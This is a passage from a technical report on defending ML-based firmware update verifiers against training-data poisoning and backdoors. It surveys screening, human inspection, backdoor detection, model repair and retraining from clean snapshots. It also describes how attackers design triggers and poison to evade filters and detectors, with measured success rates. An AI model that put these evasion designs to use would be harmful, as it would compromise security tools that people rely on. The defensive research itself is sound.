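A maker can try to find poisoned files before training. Screening methods give every training file a suspicion score, and the maker removes the files with the highest scores or sends them for review. Researchers usually measure success by poison recall, the share of poisoned files that a method removes. They have tested screening on Windows malware classifiers and, more often, on image classifiers, but apparently never on firmware.

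### What each method looks for

Isolation Forest picks out files that are easy to separate from the rest. It chooses a feature at random, splits the files at a random value, and keeps splitting each part until every file is alone. Suppose 99 files have feature values between 0 and 10 and one has a value of 100. A random split between 0 and 100 isolates the odd file on the first try nine times out of ten, while the others need many more splits. The method builds many trees of such splits and ranks the files that need the fewest on average as the most suspicious. Each tree uses only a small sample of the files, so even a large planted group has few members in any one tree. Isolation Forest should therefore catch a backdoor whose trigger uses rare feature values.

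Spectral signatures rely on the fact that all planted samples share the trigger. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and reads out its representation of each sample, which is the list of numbers in one of its inner layers. For each class, the method finds the direction *v* in which these representations vary most, and computes

score = |(representation − class average) · *v*|

According to *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a model that has learned the trigger represents the planted samples as more similar to each other than clean samples of the same class are. The trigger can then become the strongest direction of variation in these representations, and samples that lie far along that direction are suspicious.

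Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. With 250 corrupted, falsely labeled images in the training set, the model misclassified over 90% of test images that carried the trigger. After screening and retraining, that rate was within 1% of a clean model's. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports much worse results when the poisoned images had correct labels. Of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, the method flagged 135, and in most tests none of the flagged images were poisoned. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same procedure to models of source code, where backdoors succeeded every time with 1% of the training data poisoned.

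Clustering methods look for dense groups of files, because planted files that share a trigger may lie closer together than ordinary files and form their own cluster. One version splits each class into two clusters and discards the smaller. Another, HDBSCAN, finds however many dense groups there are. But harmless software also forms dense groups, and twenty consecutive releases of one brake controller would probably form a very tight cluster.

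A nearest-neighbour check compares a file's label with the labels of the *k* files most similar to it:

disagreement = (neighbours with a different label) / *k*

If 16 of the 20 nearest neighbours (*k* = 20) of a file labelled "legitimate" are labelled malicious, the disagreement is 0.8. A simple rule removes every file with a disagreement above 0.5. This check targets false labels and should do little against a clean-label backdoor, because most neighbours of a harmless file are also harmless and share its label.

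The check also misses some false labels. Yang and colleagues planted groups of five or 100 mislabelled near-copies of a target program. In a group of five, each copy has only four others among its 20 neighbours, so the check would flag all five if the other 16 neighbours are labelled correctly. In a group of 100, all 20 of a copy's neighbours can be other copies with the same false label, so the disagreement is 0. The genuine program may then also have 20 mislabelled neighbours, and the check would remove it even though its label is correct. A maker who uses this check should therefore remove near-copies first.

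Malware altered to resemble harmless software is another difficult case. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) altered malware until it evaded a classifier, labelled it harmless and added it to the training data. At a poison rate of 0.5%, the share of such malware that evaded the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. They did not test screening, but malware that already resembles harmless software may well have harmless neighbours, in which case its false label would match theirs.

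### Which features to screen

How well a screening method works can depend on which features it uses. Severi and colleagues, whose backdoor attacks on Windows malware classifiers appear in the previous section, also tested three screening methods. One of them, Isolation Forest, often found every poisoned file when it used the 32 features that mattered most to the classifier, but found about 1% of them when it used the full feature set.

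The reason is probably that a trigger changes only a few features. If it sets 16 of 2,351 features, a split on a randomly picked feature has a 0.7% chance of using one of them. If the split picks from only 32 chosen features and these include all 16, the chance is 50%. The defender can choose these features without knowing the trigger, because an effective trigger has to use features that influence the verdict.

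In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) build a clustering method on this idea. They also assume that all the poison is labelled "harmless", so they search only the files with that label. The method clusters the files on selected features, then scores the clusters repeatedly and isolates the suspicious ones. They report that it reduced attack success by up to 90% at poison rates of up to 5%, on classifiers for malware and for network traffic. It doesn't need a set of files known to be clean, which helps because checking security data requires expensive experts.

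Features from the poisoned model can be a poor choice for label checks. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an image attack that plants a backdoor by changing labels alone. With 3% of labels flipped, the model classified 99.7% of trigger-carrying images from one class as the class the attacker wanted. Dey and Islam then ran the same nearest-neighbour check on features from three models and measured how often it scored a randomly chosen flipped image higher than a randomly chosen clean one. On this measure, 0.5 is chance level.

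| Source of the features | Result for dogs relabelled as cats |
| --- | --- |
| Model trained on the flipped labels | 0.546 |
| Public image model that never used these labels | 0.967 |
| Model trained on the correct labels | 0.995 |

The first model had learned to fit the false labels, so it represented the mislabeled images much like the other images in their assigned class. The third model is only a control, since a defender with the correct labels would have nothing to check.

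Hand-picked malware features, such as file size, don't depend on labels, so a label check that uses them should largely avoid this problem. The problem could return if the defender uses a poisoned model to choose the most important features. A backdoor attack, by contrast, works only if the model learns the trigger, which can make the planted samples easier to separate from clean ones.

### Eight trigger designs tested against screening

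*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* provides the most direct evidence on malware classifiers. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues compared eight trigger designs that used the same features and differed only in those features' values. They tested the designs on two editions of EMBER, using 120,000 training samples from EMBER 2018, half of them malicious, and 208,000 from the newer EMBER 2024. The classifier was a set of boosted decision trees.

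In each experiment, the team put the trigger into harmless samples equal to 1% of the training set and did not change their labels. They chose these samples either at random or because they resembled malware. Attack success again counts only malware that the clean model had detected. The table gives averages over three runs for five of the designs, all using malware-like samples. The recall figures are for Isolation Forest on the 32 most important features.

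| Trigger design | Success, EMBER 2018 | Recall, EMBER 2018 | Success, EMBER 2024 | Recall, EMBER 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare values | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Uncommon but not rare values | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |
| Mixed design | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| Combination common in harmless files | 86.9% | 0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
| Typical harmless pattern | 42.7% | 0% | 67.2% | 0% |

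The other three designs succeeded 89% to 99% of the time, and Isolation Forest removed 79% to 100% of their poisoned samples. Accuracy on clean data was about 98% for EMBER 2018 and 99% for EMBER 2024, so ordinary tests would not have revealed any of the attacks.

These success rates are for models trained without screening, so they don't show how well the attack would work if screening removed only some of the poison. On EMBER 2018, for example, a recall of 90% would leave about 120 of the 1,200 poisoned samples, and the experiments don't show whether 120 would be enough to teach the model the trigger.

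Choosing the samples at random made the attacks much weaker. The trigger with rare values succeeded 78% of the time on EMBER 2018 but only 16% on EMBER 2024. The common combination succeeded 47% and 7% of the time, respectively, and no design exceeded 18% on EMBER 2024. Utomo and colleagues attribute the difference to how close malware-like harmless files lie to the model's boundary. An adversary who can only add a trigger to whatever files are available may therefore achieve success rates far below those in the table.

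The other two screening methods gave roughly similar results, though neither worked as well against the most conspicuous triggers. HDBSCAN removed 64% to 77% of the poison for the rare-value trigger and one similar design, and 27% to 44% for the mixed design and the uncommon values. Spectral signatures removed 59% to 98% and 1% to 10%, respectively. HDBSCAN was the best of the three against the harder-to-find triggers. A maker could combine it with Isolation Forest, but this would probably remove more clean files as well.

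The exact figures are uncertain. Several varied by almost 20 percentage points between runs, including the success rates of the mixed design on EMBER 2018 and the common combination on EMBER 2024. In the earlier experiments by Severi and colleagues, a trigger built from common combinations got only 17% of malware past a similar classifier at the same poison rate. Utomo and colleagues also changed lists of features rather than actual programs, so some of the value combinations might be impossible in a working program.

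### Why a strong trigger is easier to find

As with the simple classifier in the previous section, a rare pattern is a stronger signal than a common one. Suppose there are 60,000 legitimate and 60,000 malicious training files, and the adversary adds a pattern to 1,200 of the legitimate ones. If the pattern occurs naturally in 10 files of each class, legitimate files containing it outnumber malicious ones 121 to 1. If it occurs naturally in 6,000 of each, the ratio is only 1.2 to 1.

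Planted files are also much harder to spot when they use the common pattern, because they make up only 1,200 of the 13,200 files that contain it, compared with 1,200 of the 1,220 files that contain the rare pattern.

The same trade-off appears in spectral signatures. If a share *p* of the files in a class is shifted by a distance *d* in one direction, the variance in that direction grows by about

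*p* (1 − *p*) *d*²

In this example *p* is 2%, since all the poison is in the legitimate class, and the added variance is 0.0196 *d*². Suppose ordinary differences between programs produce a variance of 5 in their strongest direction and 1 in the trigger's direction. The trigger's direction becomes the strongest only if *d* is more than about 14 standard deviations. A trigger that moves 16 independent features by four standard deviations each gives *d* = 4 × √16 = 16, which is enough. If it moves them by only one standard deviation each, *d* is 4 and the variance rises from 1 to 1.3, so the method picks out an ordinary difference between programs instead.

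This calculation overestimates how much a common pattern weakens the attack. A flexible model can learn an unusual combination of values even if each value is common. This may be why some of the better-hidden triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

An attacker faces a similar trade-off in choosing how many files to plant. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found that more poison makes a backdoor in an image classifier harder to remove but easier to detect. They measured both effects on trained models, not by screening the data.

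An adversary who knows the defender's screening method can design poison to pass it. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, point out that common filters assume poison lies far from clean data, and that attacks can evade these filters by placing poisoned samples close together. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, built three attacks that got past a range of filters, including nearest-neighbour and spectral ones. With 3% poison, the attacks raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%. Older attacks that ignored screening failed against the same filters. Stopping such older attacks is therefore weak evidence that a filter will stop an adversary who prepares for screening.

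### Searching with a few verified samples

The methods so far have no confirmed example of poison to work from. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start with a few samples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. For each remaining sample, their method calculates an estimated probability that it is poisoned:

probability = (total weight of the verified poisoned samples) / (total weight of all verified samples)

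A verified sample's weight is exp(*τ* × similarity), so it grows quickly with similarity to the sample under examination. Suppose *τ* is 13 and the expert has verified 20 clean images and two poisoned ones. An image with a similarity of 0.6 to every clean image and 0.9 to both poisoned ones gets a 0.83 probability of being poisoned. The method removes it because the probability is above the limit of 0.5. If its similarity to the poisoned images were only 0.7, the probability would be 0.27 and the image would stay.

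Han and colleagues used 22 verified images, two clean ones from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two poisoned ones. They computed similarity with a model they had trained on a different image collection, so the poison could not influence it. They first tested three clean-label attacks that aim to get a single chosen image misclassified. The method found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and limited attack success to 5%. It removed between 770 and 1,000 images, of which 35% to 51% were clean.

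SAGE worked less well against clean-label backdoors, which are the closer comparison for an update verifier. It reduced the success rates of four such attacks from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. One competing method reduced all four to about 10% or less, but it discarded so much data that clean accuracy fell to about 50%. SAGE kept clean accuracy at 93% or higher.

The choice of clean samples also mattered. The method wrongly removed about 200 clean images when the researchers took the same number of samples from each class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they picked the samples at random. In firmware, the equivalent of sampling each class equally would be to verify a few releases from each product line.

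A maker that has discovered an intrusion in its build system might already have two poisoned files to start from. It would still need a good measure of similarity between firmware files, and Han and colleagues say that data other than images would need a separate evaluation. They also didn't test an adversary who makes the poisoned samples differ from one another. This might weaken the attack, but the two known samples would then be of little help in finding the rest.

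### What human inspectors miss

Without a known intrusion, someone has to find the first poisoned samples by inspection. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how well people do this. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each 10% poisoned by a different attack, and hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies. Three inspectors examined each set and judged whether each image was clean and matched its label.

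| What the attack changed | Poisoned images missed |
| --- | --- |
| Labels only | 8% |
| Labels and images | 11% |
| Images only, with labels left correct | over 86% |

The inspectors also flagged 9% of the clean images. In the last category, they did barely better than random guessing, which would have missed about 90% of the poisoned images.

These error rates make it difficult to collect even the two poisoned samples that SAGE needs. At a poison rate of 1%, inspectors would have to look at about 1,430 images to catch two of the 14 poisoned ones, and they would also flag about 130 clean images. An expert would then have to examine all the flagged images more thoroughly to find the two poisoned ones.

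Mistakes in a set of supposedly clean samples can be just as damaging. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that learns from 100 clean images and catches 99.95% of the poison from one standard attack. When one of the 100 was poisoned, it caught 3%. They propose selecting the clean subset automatically, using the fact that a model trained on clean data does badly on poisoned data. In their tests against a wide range of attacks, every sample this method selected was clean. When Han and colleagues used the method to rank images and discarded the 1,000 most suspicious, they removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned ones. The method may therefore be better at choosing a small reference set than at cleaning a whole collection.

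Firmware analysts have more expertise than people who label small images, and carefully analyzing a program takes far longer than labeling an image. But this expertise may not help much against a clean-label backdoor, because the planted files really are harmless. To find the poison, an analyst would have to ask why several unrelated harmless files share the same odd feature.

### What filtering costs

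Most screening methods remove far more clean files than poisoned ones. The table shows Severi and colleagues' results for boosted trees, with 6,000 poisoned files and a training set containing about 300,000 files labelled harmless. The counts of harmless files may include the poisoned ones, which are also labelled harmless.

| Trigger and method | Poisoned files removed | Harmless files removed | Attack success, before and after |
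| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare values, Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 41%, then 1% |
| Rare values, HDBSCAN | 3,825 | 102,251 | 41%, then 26% |
| Rare values, spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 41%, then 29% |
| Blends in, Isolation Forest | 204 | 8,927 | 17%, then 16% |
| Blends in, HDBSCAN | 1,607 | 115,282 | 17%, then 16% |
| Blends in, spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 17%, then 21% |

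Isolation Forest was effective against the rare-value trigger and discarded few harmless files. Against the trigger that blends in, HDBSCAN discarded more than a third of the harmless files with almost no benefit.

Dey and Islam found that SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures, stopped an attack on an image classifier by deleting 20% of every class. Their check on features from the public image model deleted 6% and gave higher clean accuracy and lower attack success. In three harder cases, about a quarter of the attack survived that check. They also found that the method with the better detection score sometimes left the more dangerous model, so they recommend judging a screening method by retraining on the data it keeps. A maker can't measure the remaining attack success because it doesn't know the adversary's trigger, but it could test its screening by planting its own harmless trigger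 in a copy of the training set.

Filtering out even a small share of a verifier's training files can discard many clean ones. Removing 2% of 120,000 files discards 2,400. At a poison rate of 1%, only 1,200 files are poisoned, so at least half of the discarded files are clean. If the filter misses all the poison, all 2,400 are clean and the poison rate rises slightly, from 1% to 1.02%. A filter that removes a fixed share discards files even when there has been no attack. If the maker applied it to the same collection every month and deleted the files for good, about 22% of the collection would be gone after a year.

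The clean files that Isolation Forest removes are the unusual ones, which can include legitimate firmware. For example, a maker may have thousands of files for newer products but only 30 releases for an old brake controller with its own chip and compiler. Those 30 could easily fall within the most unusual 2%. A verifier trained without them would have no examples of that controller's normal firmware and might reject its next safety fix. Overall accuracy would hardly change, because so few test files come from that controller.

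To limit this damage, the maker can set suspicious files aside instead of deleting them, and count how many come from each product line. If most of a product's releases are among them, the product is probably unusual rather than poisoned, although an intruder who altered all of its releases could produce the same pattern. At ten minutes per file, reviewing 2,400 files would take 400 hours, so the maker could start with its own firmware, where losing a legitimate file does the most harm. It could leave out suspicious files from public collections if it has plenty of similar ones.

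## Testing and repairing a trained verifier

If screening misses the poisoned data, the maker may train a verifier that contains a backdoor. The maker would then have to find the backdoor by testing the finished model, and either remove it or train a new model. The evidence on both steps comes from classifiers for Windows programs, Android apps, network traffic and images, so we can only infer that it applies to update verifiers.

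### Why a test set cannot clear a model

Held-out test files don't contain the trigger, so a model's accuracy on them says nothing about its verdicts on files that do.

*PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) compared neural networks trained with and without poisoned data. The Windows test set was EMBER's, which has 200,000 files. The Android attack protected only one malware family. The last column gives the share of trigger-carrying malware that each model accepted, including malware that an unpoisoned model would also have accepted.

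| Files and poison rate | Clean accuracy | Malware with the trigger accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Windows, no poison | 98.99% | 70.2% |
| Windows, 0.5% | 98.94% | 97.7% |
| Windows, 2% | 99.07% | 99.6% |
| Android, no poison | 98.52% | 0.01% |
| Android, 0.5% | 98.53% | 82.9% |
| Android, 1% | 98.48% | 99.9% |

With 200,000 files, the sampling error in the accuracy is only about 0.04 percentage points. The test therefore measures accuracy on ordinary files very precisely, but its result would be the same whether the model accepted all of the malware with the trigger or none of it, and adding more clean files wouldn't change that. Even if the trigger occurred by chance in 10 of the malicious test files and the model accepted all 10, accuracy would fall by only 0.005 percentage points.

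The maker has no realistic chance of finding a trigger by adding random patterns to malicious files and checking whether any get through. With 10,000 features, a typical number for an Android classifier, there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20. A model may respond to part of a trigger, which improves the odds, but not enough to make random guessing practical.

The maker also needs an unpoisoned model for comparison. In the Windows results, the unpoisoned model already accepted 70% of the malware with the trigger, so most of the attack's success came from evasion rather than poisoning.

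### Three ways to look for a backdoor

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign samples from every other class to that one. Suppose a model sorts images into ten classes, and the smallest change is about 80 pixels for nine of them but only 9 pixels for the tenth. The tenth class probably has a backdoor, because a trigger lets a small change move samples from any other class into it.

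A verifier has only two classes, "legitimate" and "malicious", so neither can stand out as an outlier. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, adapted the method to an Android malware classifier and compared the sizes of the reconstructed triggers directly. In clean models, adding 21 features was enough to get malware accepted. In three models with a backdoor, it took 28, 20 and 22 features, so trigger size did not reliably distinguish them from clean models. Each reconstructed trigger worked more than 99% of the time, even in the clean models. The search had apparently found combinations of features that evade the classifier without any poisoning.

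STRIP inspects each file when the model is in use. It blends the file with many clean ones and records how much the model's verdict varies. An ordinary file loses its character when blended, so the model becomes unsure. A trigger may survive the blending and keep producing the same verdict. STRIP measures this with entropy:

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the model's estimated probability that the blended file is legitimate. The entropy is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.08 when *p* is 0.99. STRIP flags a file if its blends have unusually low entropy.

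Yang and colleagues tested STRIP on 2,000 clean and 2,000 trigger-carrying Android apps, blending each with 100 others. Against an ordinary backdoor, which works for any malware, STRIP missed 34% of the apps with the trigger when set to flag 15% of the clean ones, and 97% when set to flag only 3%. For a maker with 20 updates a year, the 15% setting would mean about three false alarms. Part of the problem is that an app's feature list is mostly zeros, and adding two lists together produces combinations that no real app has. The model's predictions may then be uncertain even when the trigger is present.

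MNTD is a classifier that detects backdoors in other classifiers. The defender trains thousands of small models, half of them clean and half with random backdoors, and records each model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. MNTD learns to tell the two groups apart from these outputs. A refined version also adjusts the inputs to make the two groups' outputs differ as much as possible.

Yang and colleagues tested MNTD on the clean-label backdoor for Windows malware that Severi and colleagues published in 2020, using the variant whose trigger blends in. They trained 4,608 practice models, each on 2% of the clean training data, and then tested MNTD on 128 clean and 128 backdoored boosted-tree models, with a poison rate of 4%. MNTD reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.919 with adjusted inputs and 0.800 without them. The AUC is the probability that MNTD gives a randomly chosen backdoored model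 a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance level.

MNTD benefited here from a defender who had clean data to train on and knew which 35 of the 2,351 features an adversary could change.

An AUC of 0.919 also leaves some doubt for a maker that has only one model to test. A detector with that AUC might, for example, catch 84% of backdoored models and flag 16% of clean ones. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, only about one alarm in 20 would be correct. An alarm would still be a good reason to look more closely at the training data.

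### A backdoor for one malware family

Yang and colleagues next developed Jigsaw Puzzle, an attack that relies on malware authors having little reason to protect anyone else's malware. Its trigger is meant to work only when combined with characteristics that the attacker's own malware family already shares. Other malware with the same trigger should still be detected, so the backdoor changes fewer of the model's verdicts.

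The team tested the attack on a neural network with one hidden layer, using about 150,000 Android apps, of which roughly 10% were malicious. They planted the trigger in about 100 harmless apps, a poison rate of 0.1%, without changing any labels. For ten randomly chosen malware families, the poisoned model accepted 74% to 98% of each family's malware when it carried the trigger, counting only malware that a clean model had detected. It also accepted 9% to 66% of other malware with the trigger, so the attack was only partly selective. Performance on clean apps hardly changed.

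Including correctly labelled samples of the family in the training data gave the defender little protection. The attack still succeeded at least 88% of the time in the three families tested, even when the training data included about two thirds of the family's samples, labelled as malicious.

The table compares AUCs for detecting an ordinary backdoor and for detecting Jigsaw Puzzle, on the same Android data and type of model.

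| Detector | Ordinary backdoor | Jigsaw Puzzle, three families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STRIP | 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.49 |
| MNTD, fixed inputs | 0.84 | 0.51 to 0.56 |
| MNTD, adjusted inputs | 0.96 | 0.52 to 0.55 |

These figures are a better comparison than the 0.919 for Windows malware, but they may still exaggerate the effect of selectivity. For the ordinary backdoor, MNTD's practice triggers and the real trigger both used the features most typical of harmless apps. For Jigsaw Puzzle, the practice triggers could use any of the 10,000 features, so they were less likely to resemble the real one.

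Yang and colleagues then built the triggers into working apps, which left them 2,171 features to choose from. The attack succeeded 79% to 93% of the time, and MNTD's AUC stayed close to 0.5 even when the defender knew which features were available.

MNTD might do better if its practice models contained selective backdoors. The defender would have to guess which malware the adversary wants to protect, and Yang and colleagues suggest scanning one family at a time. They note that an adversary could respond by splitting a family into smaller groups with different triggers. In an update pipeline, the family the adversary wants to protect may not exist yet when the maker tests the model.

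### Removing a backdoor with clean data

PBP, the method by Nguyen and colleagues, tries to repair any model that might have a backdoor, without first testing whether it does. It is meant for an organisation that bought a classifier or otherwise can't retrain it from the original data. The defender needs full access to a neural network's internals and a small set of clean files, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

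PBP relies on traces that the poison leaves in the network. Many neural networks contain normalisation layers, which store the average and spread of the signals passing through them during training. In a poisoned model, these statistics reflect both clean and poisoned files. PBP trains a new network on the clean files while forcing its signals to match the stored statistics. It then marks the 5% of neurons that this training adjusts most as the likely carriers of the backdoor.

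PBP then returns to the original model, adds random noise to its parameters, and trains it further on the clean files. In every other step, it reverses the adjustments to the marked neurons. The ordinary steps preserve the model's ability to classify clean files, and the reversed steps are meant to stop the trigger from affecting the verdict.

According to the abstract, PBP cuts attack success from 100% to almost 0% with clean data equal to 1% of the training set. This result comes from the Android experiments with Jigsaw Puzzle, where 1% was just under 1,000 apps. Across poison rates from 0.5% to 5%, the attack succeeded 80% to 100% of the time before the repair, and clean accuracy was about 98.6%.

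| Clean data, as a share of the training set | Attack success after repair | Clean accuracy after repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.7% to 4.0% | 91.3% to 95.7% |
| 2% | 0.2% to 18.4% | 93.6% to 96.5% |
| 5% | 8.2% to 14.9% | 96.3% to 96.5% |
| 10% | 0.9% to 13.3% | 96.6% to 96.9% |

The loss of accuracy with 1% clean data is much worse than it looks, because about 90% of the apps are harmless and a classifier that accepted everything would be about 90% accurate. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss to harmless files that the repaired model rejects. If these rejections account for the whole loss, the repaired models newly reject between 3% and 8% of legitimate apps. Larger clean sets preserved more accuracy but didn't reliably lower attack success, so the very low attack success rates in the first row may be partly due to chance.

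Another 20 rounds of training on the clean data recovered part of the accuracy. With 10% clean data, accuracy rose to between 97.5% and 98.2%, and attack success ended between 0.03% and 8%.

The repair was less complete on Windows malware. Even with 10% clean data, the repaired model still accepted 15% to 18% of the malware with the trigger, and accuracy fell from 99% to about 96.5%. But the unpoisoned model had accepted 70% of that malware, so PBP did more than undo the poisoning. It probably made the model flag files as malware more readily in general, which would also explain the extra false alarms.

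Further training on clean data alone did not reliably remove the backdoors. Attack success stayed above 99% on Windows malware and between 80% and 100% on Android malware. Resetting the model's last layer before further training sometimes removed Jigsaw Puzzle and sometimes had almost no effect. None of these simpler methods worked on the older Windows backdoor. Jigsaw Puzzle was therefore easier to remove than the Windows backdoor, although it was harder for MNTD to detect.

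Finding suitable clean data may be the biggest obstacle for a firmware maker. When the clean set contained malware from only three families, all the malware with the trigger still got through after repair with PBP. With about 30 families, less than 1% did. When the clean set had one malicious app for every 100 harmless ones, half of the malware still got through. A maker that has never seen malicious firmware would have to borrow malware from elsewhere, and malware for phones or desktop computers may differ too much from its own files to be useful.

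All these results come from PBP's own developers, who tested it against existing attacks. An adversary who expected this kind of repair might choose a different backdoor.

### What works on decision trees

Many malware classifiers are tree ensembles, such as random forests or boosted trees, which have no neurons to inspect or adjust. A backdoor in boosted trees can also survive further training. Suppose a model accepts any file with a total score below 0, and its existing trees give a malicious update with the trigger a total of −4. The maker adds new trees and fits them to the model's errors on clean files. None of those files contain the trigger, so the backdoor causes no errors for the new trees to correct, and the malicious update's total could stay close to −4.

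| Method | What it requires | Tree ensembles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Cleanse | A search for small changes, and preferably many classes | Poor fit, as a verifier has two classes |
| STRIP | Scores for blended files | Possible in principle |
| MNTD | Responses to chosen inputs | Tested on boosted trees |
| PBP | Signals inside a neural network | Not applicable |
| Selective Amnesia | Repeated further training | Not applicable |
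| Filtering and retraining | The training data | Tested on boosted trees |

Selective Amnesia first trains a model on deliberately wrong labels to erase what it has learned about both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with clean data. Severi and colleagues (2024) tried it on a neural network that detects infected computers from their network traffic. Clean data equal to 1% of the training set was too little to stop the attack. With 5%, attack success fell from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% didn't stop it completely. The researchers did not test tree ensembles because there is no well-defined way to fine-tune them.

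They recommend removing the poison from the training data and training a new model, which works for any type of classifier. Security models are usually small, so retraining takes little computation. Their clustering method from the previous section first treats the largest cluster of files labelled harmless as clean. It trains a temporary model on that cluster and all the malicious files, then measures how badly the model predicts the labels in each remaining cluster. It adds the clusters with the best predictions to the training set and repeats the process until the set includes 80% of the clusters. Poisoned clusters should be among those left over, because a model trained without the trigger predicts their labels badly.

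The defender can discard the remaining clusters (filtering) or replace the values of their most important features with values from clean files (patching). Severi and colleagues compared the two on boosted trees, using 60,000 Windows files. The table shows attack success, counting only malware that a clean model would have detected.

| Poison rate | No defence | Filtering | Patching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
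| 0.5% | 24.5% | 6.2% | 25.7% |
| 1% | 34.3% | 7.0% | 25.1% |
| 2% | 59.4% | 21.0% | 68.2% |
| 4% | 98.7% | 6.2% | not reported |

Each figure averages only two runs for each of two attack variants, so the 21% may be a chance result. Another version of the filter looks for clusters on which the model's predictions improve unusually sharply after training on them. It kept attack success between 5.6% and 7.0% at all four poison rates. The false-alarm rate was about 2% with filtering and 1.6% with patching. Patching prevented some legitimate files from being rejected but did almost nothing to stop the attack.

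The assumption that the largest cluster is clean could fail in an update pipeline. If an intruder in the build system added the same pattern to every release of the maker's best-selling controller, the largest cluster might be full of poisoned files. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could spread the trigger over both important and unimportant features, which would make the poisoned files harder to cluster but would probably also weaken the attack.

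### Removing known poison from a model

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training samples without retraining the whole model. Ideally, the resulting model is the same as one trained without them. Much of the research deals with privacy, where someone asks a company to delete their data and the company knows exactly which samples to remove.

Unlearning can work when the maker knows all the poisoned samples. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) tests it on an image classifier with flipped labels and reports that accuracy recovered significantly, even when half of the samples were poisoned. But in *MUBox* (2025), which compares unlearning methods on a larger network, again with known poison, a method called PGU failed to preserve accuracy when the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Results also varied a lot between label flipping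 and backdoors, so success against one kind of poison is weak evidence that a method will remove another.

After a real attack, the maker may have found only some of the planted files. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that even full retraining then fails, because the remaining poison plants the backdoor again. In the simple classifier from the section on backdoors, 98 planted files got a malicious update accepted, while two legitimate and two malicious files already had the pattern. If the maker removes some of the planted files and retrains, the odds become:

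| Planted files removed | Odds that the update is malicious | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 98 | 20 × 2/100 = 0.40 | accepted |
| 49 of 98 | 20 × 2/51 = 0.78 | accepted |
| 61 of 98 | 20 × 2/39 = 1.03 | rejected |

Finding half of the poison and retraining on the rest would leave the backdoor in place.

Schoepf and Foster propose an unlearning method that uses the known poisoned samples to remove the effect of the unknown ones as well. They report that it lowers a model's accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the earlier method it is based on. A method like this could help a maker that has found a few planted files and can't trace the others, but only if it also works on the maker's type of model.

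*Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poison designed to slow certain fast unlearning methods, which removes much of their advantage over retraining. This advantage is already small for tree-based verifiers because they take little compute to retrain.

### Retraining from a trusted snapshot

A maker that has kept dated copies of its training data can retrain its verifier on a copy from before the attack. Suppose an intruder entered the build system in March, the maker retrained the verifier in June, and someone discovered the intrusion in September. A copy from February contains none of the intruder's files, so the maker can train a new model on it without identifying which files were poisoned. This works for both trees and neural networks.

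The maker has to train the new model from scratch or from a model that also predates March. Continuing from the June model would risk keeping the backdoor, as the failed attempts at further training on clean data show. The maker also has to exclude any later labels the poisoned verifier produced.

However, the new model has not been trained on software released since February. It would probably detect newer malware less well, as the tests on Python packages by Montaruli and colleagues suggest, and it might reject legitimate updates built with a newer compiler. The maker can add newer files back once someone has reviewed them independently. Until then, the maker may have to suspend the verifier or use it with closer human review.

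| Option | What the maker needs | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair with PBP | A neural network and varied clean data | More false rejections, and some of the attack may survive |
| Unlearning | The poisoned files, or at least some of them | Results vary with the attack |
| Filtering and retraining | The full training set | Poison that the filter misses stays in |
| Retraining from a snapshot | Data from before the attack | The model is out of date |

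The snapshot is probably the best starting point for a maker that trains its own tree-based verifier and can determine when the attack began. If the date is uncertain, an older snapshot is safer but reduces detection more. A maker that bought its verifier may not have this choice unless the supplier kept the data.

An investigation may also uncover the trigger, for example in a malicious update that got through. The maker can then add the trigger to malicious files that the new model normally rejects. If the model still rejects all 300 files in a random sample, the maker can be 95% confident that the true attack success rate on files of that kind is below 1%. If it accepts many of them and the snapshot is clean, the trigger works as evasion even without poisoning, so removing poison won't solve the problem.

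## Recording and authenticating where training data came from

Retraining from a snapshot helps only if nobody has altered the snapshot, and removing a compromised supplier's files requires knowing which files they are. Provenance records help with both problems by providing a verifiable account of where each training sample and its label came from and what happened to them later. Nobody appears to have tested these records on an update verifier, so the experiments and measurements below come from image, text and sound data.

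### The record of a single sample

Suppose a supplier delivers new firmware for a brake controller, and the maker wants to train its verifier on the file. A complete record might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Field | Entry | What the maker can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File hash | 9c41… | Check that the file hasn't changed |
| Source | Supplier B | Find everything else from that supplier |
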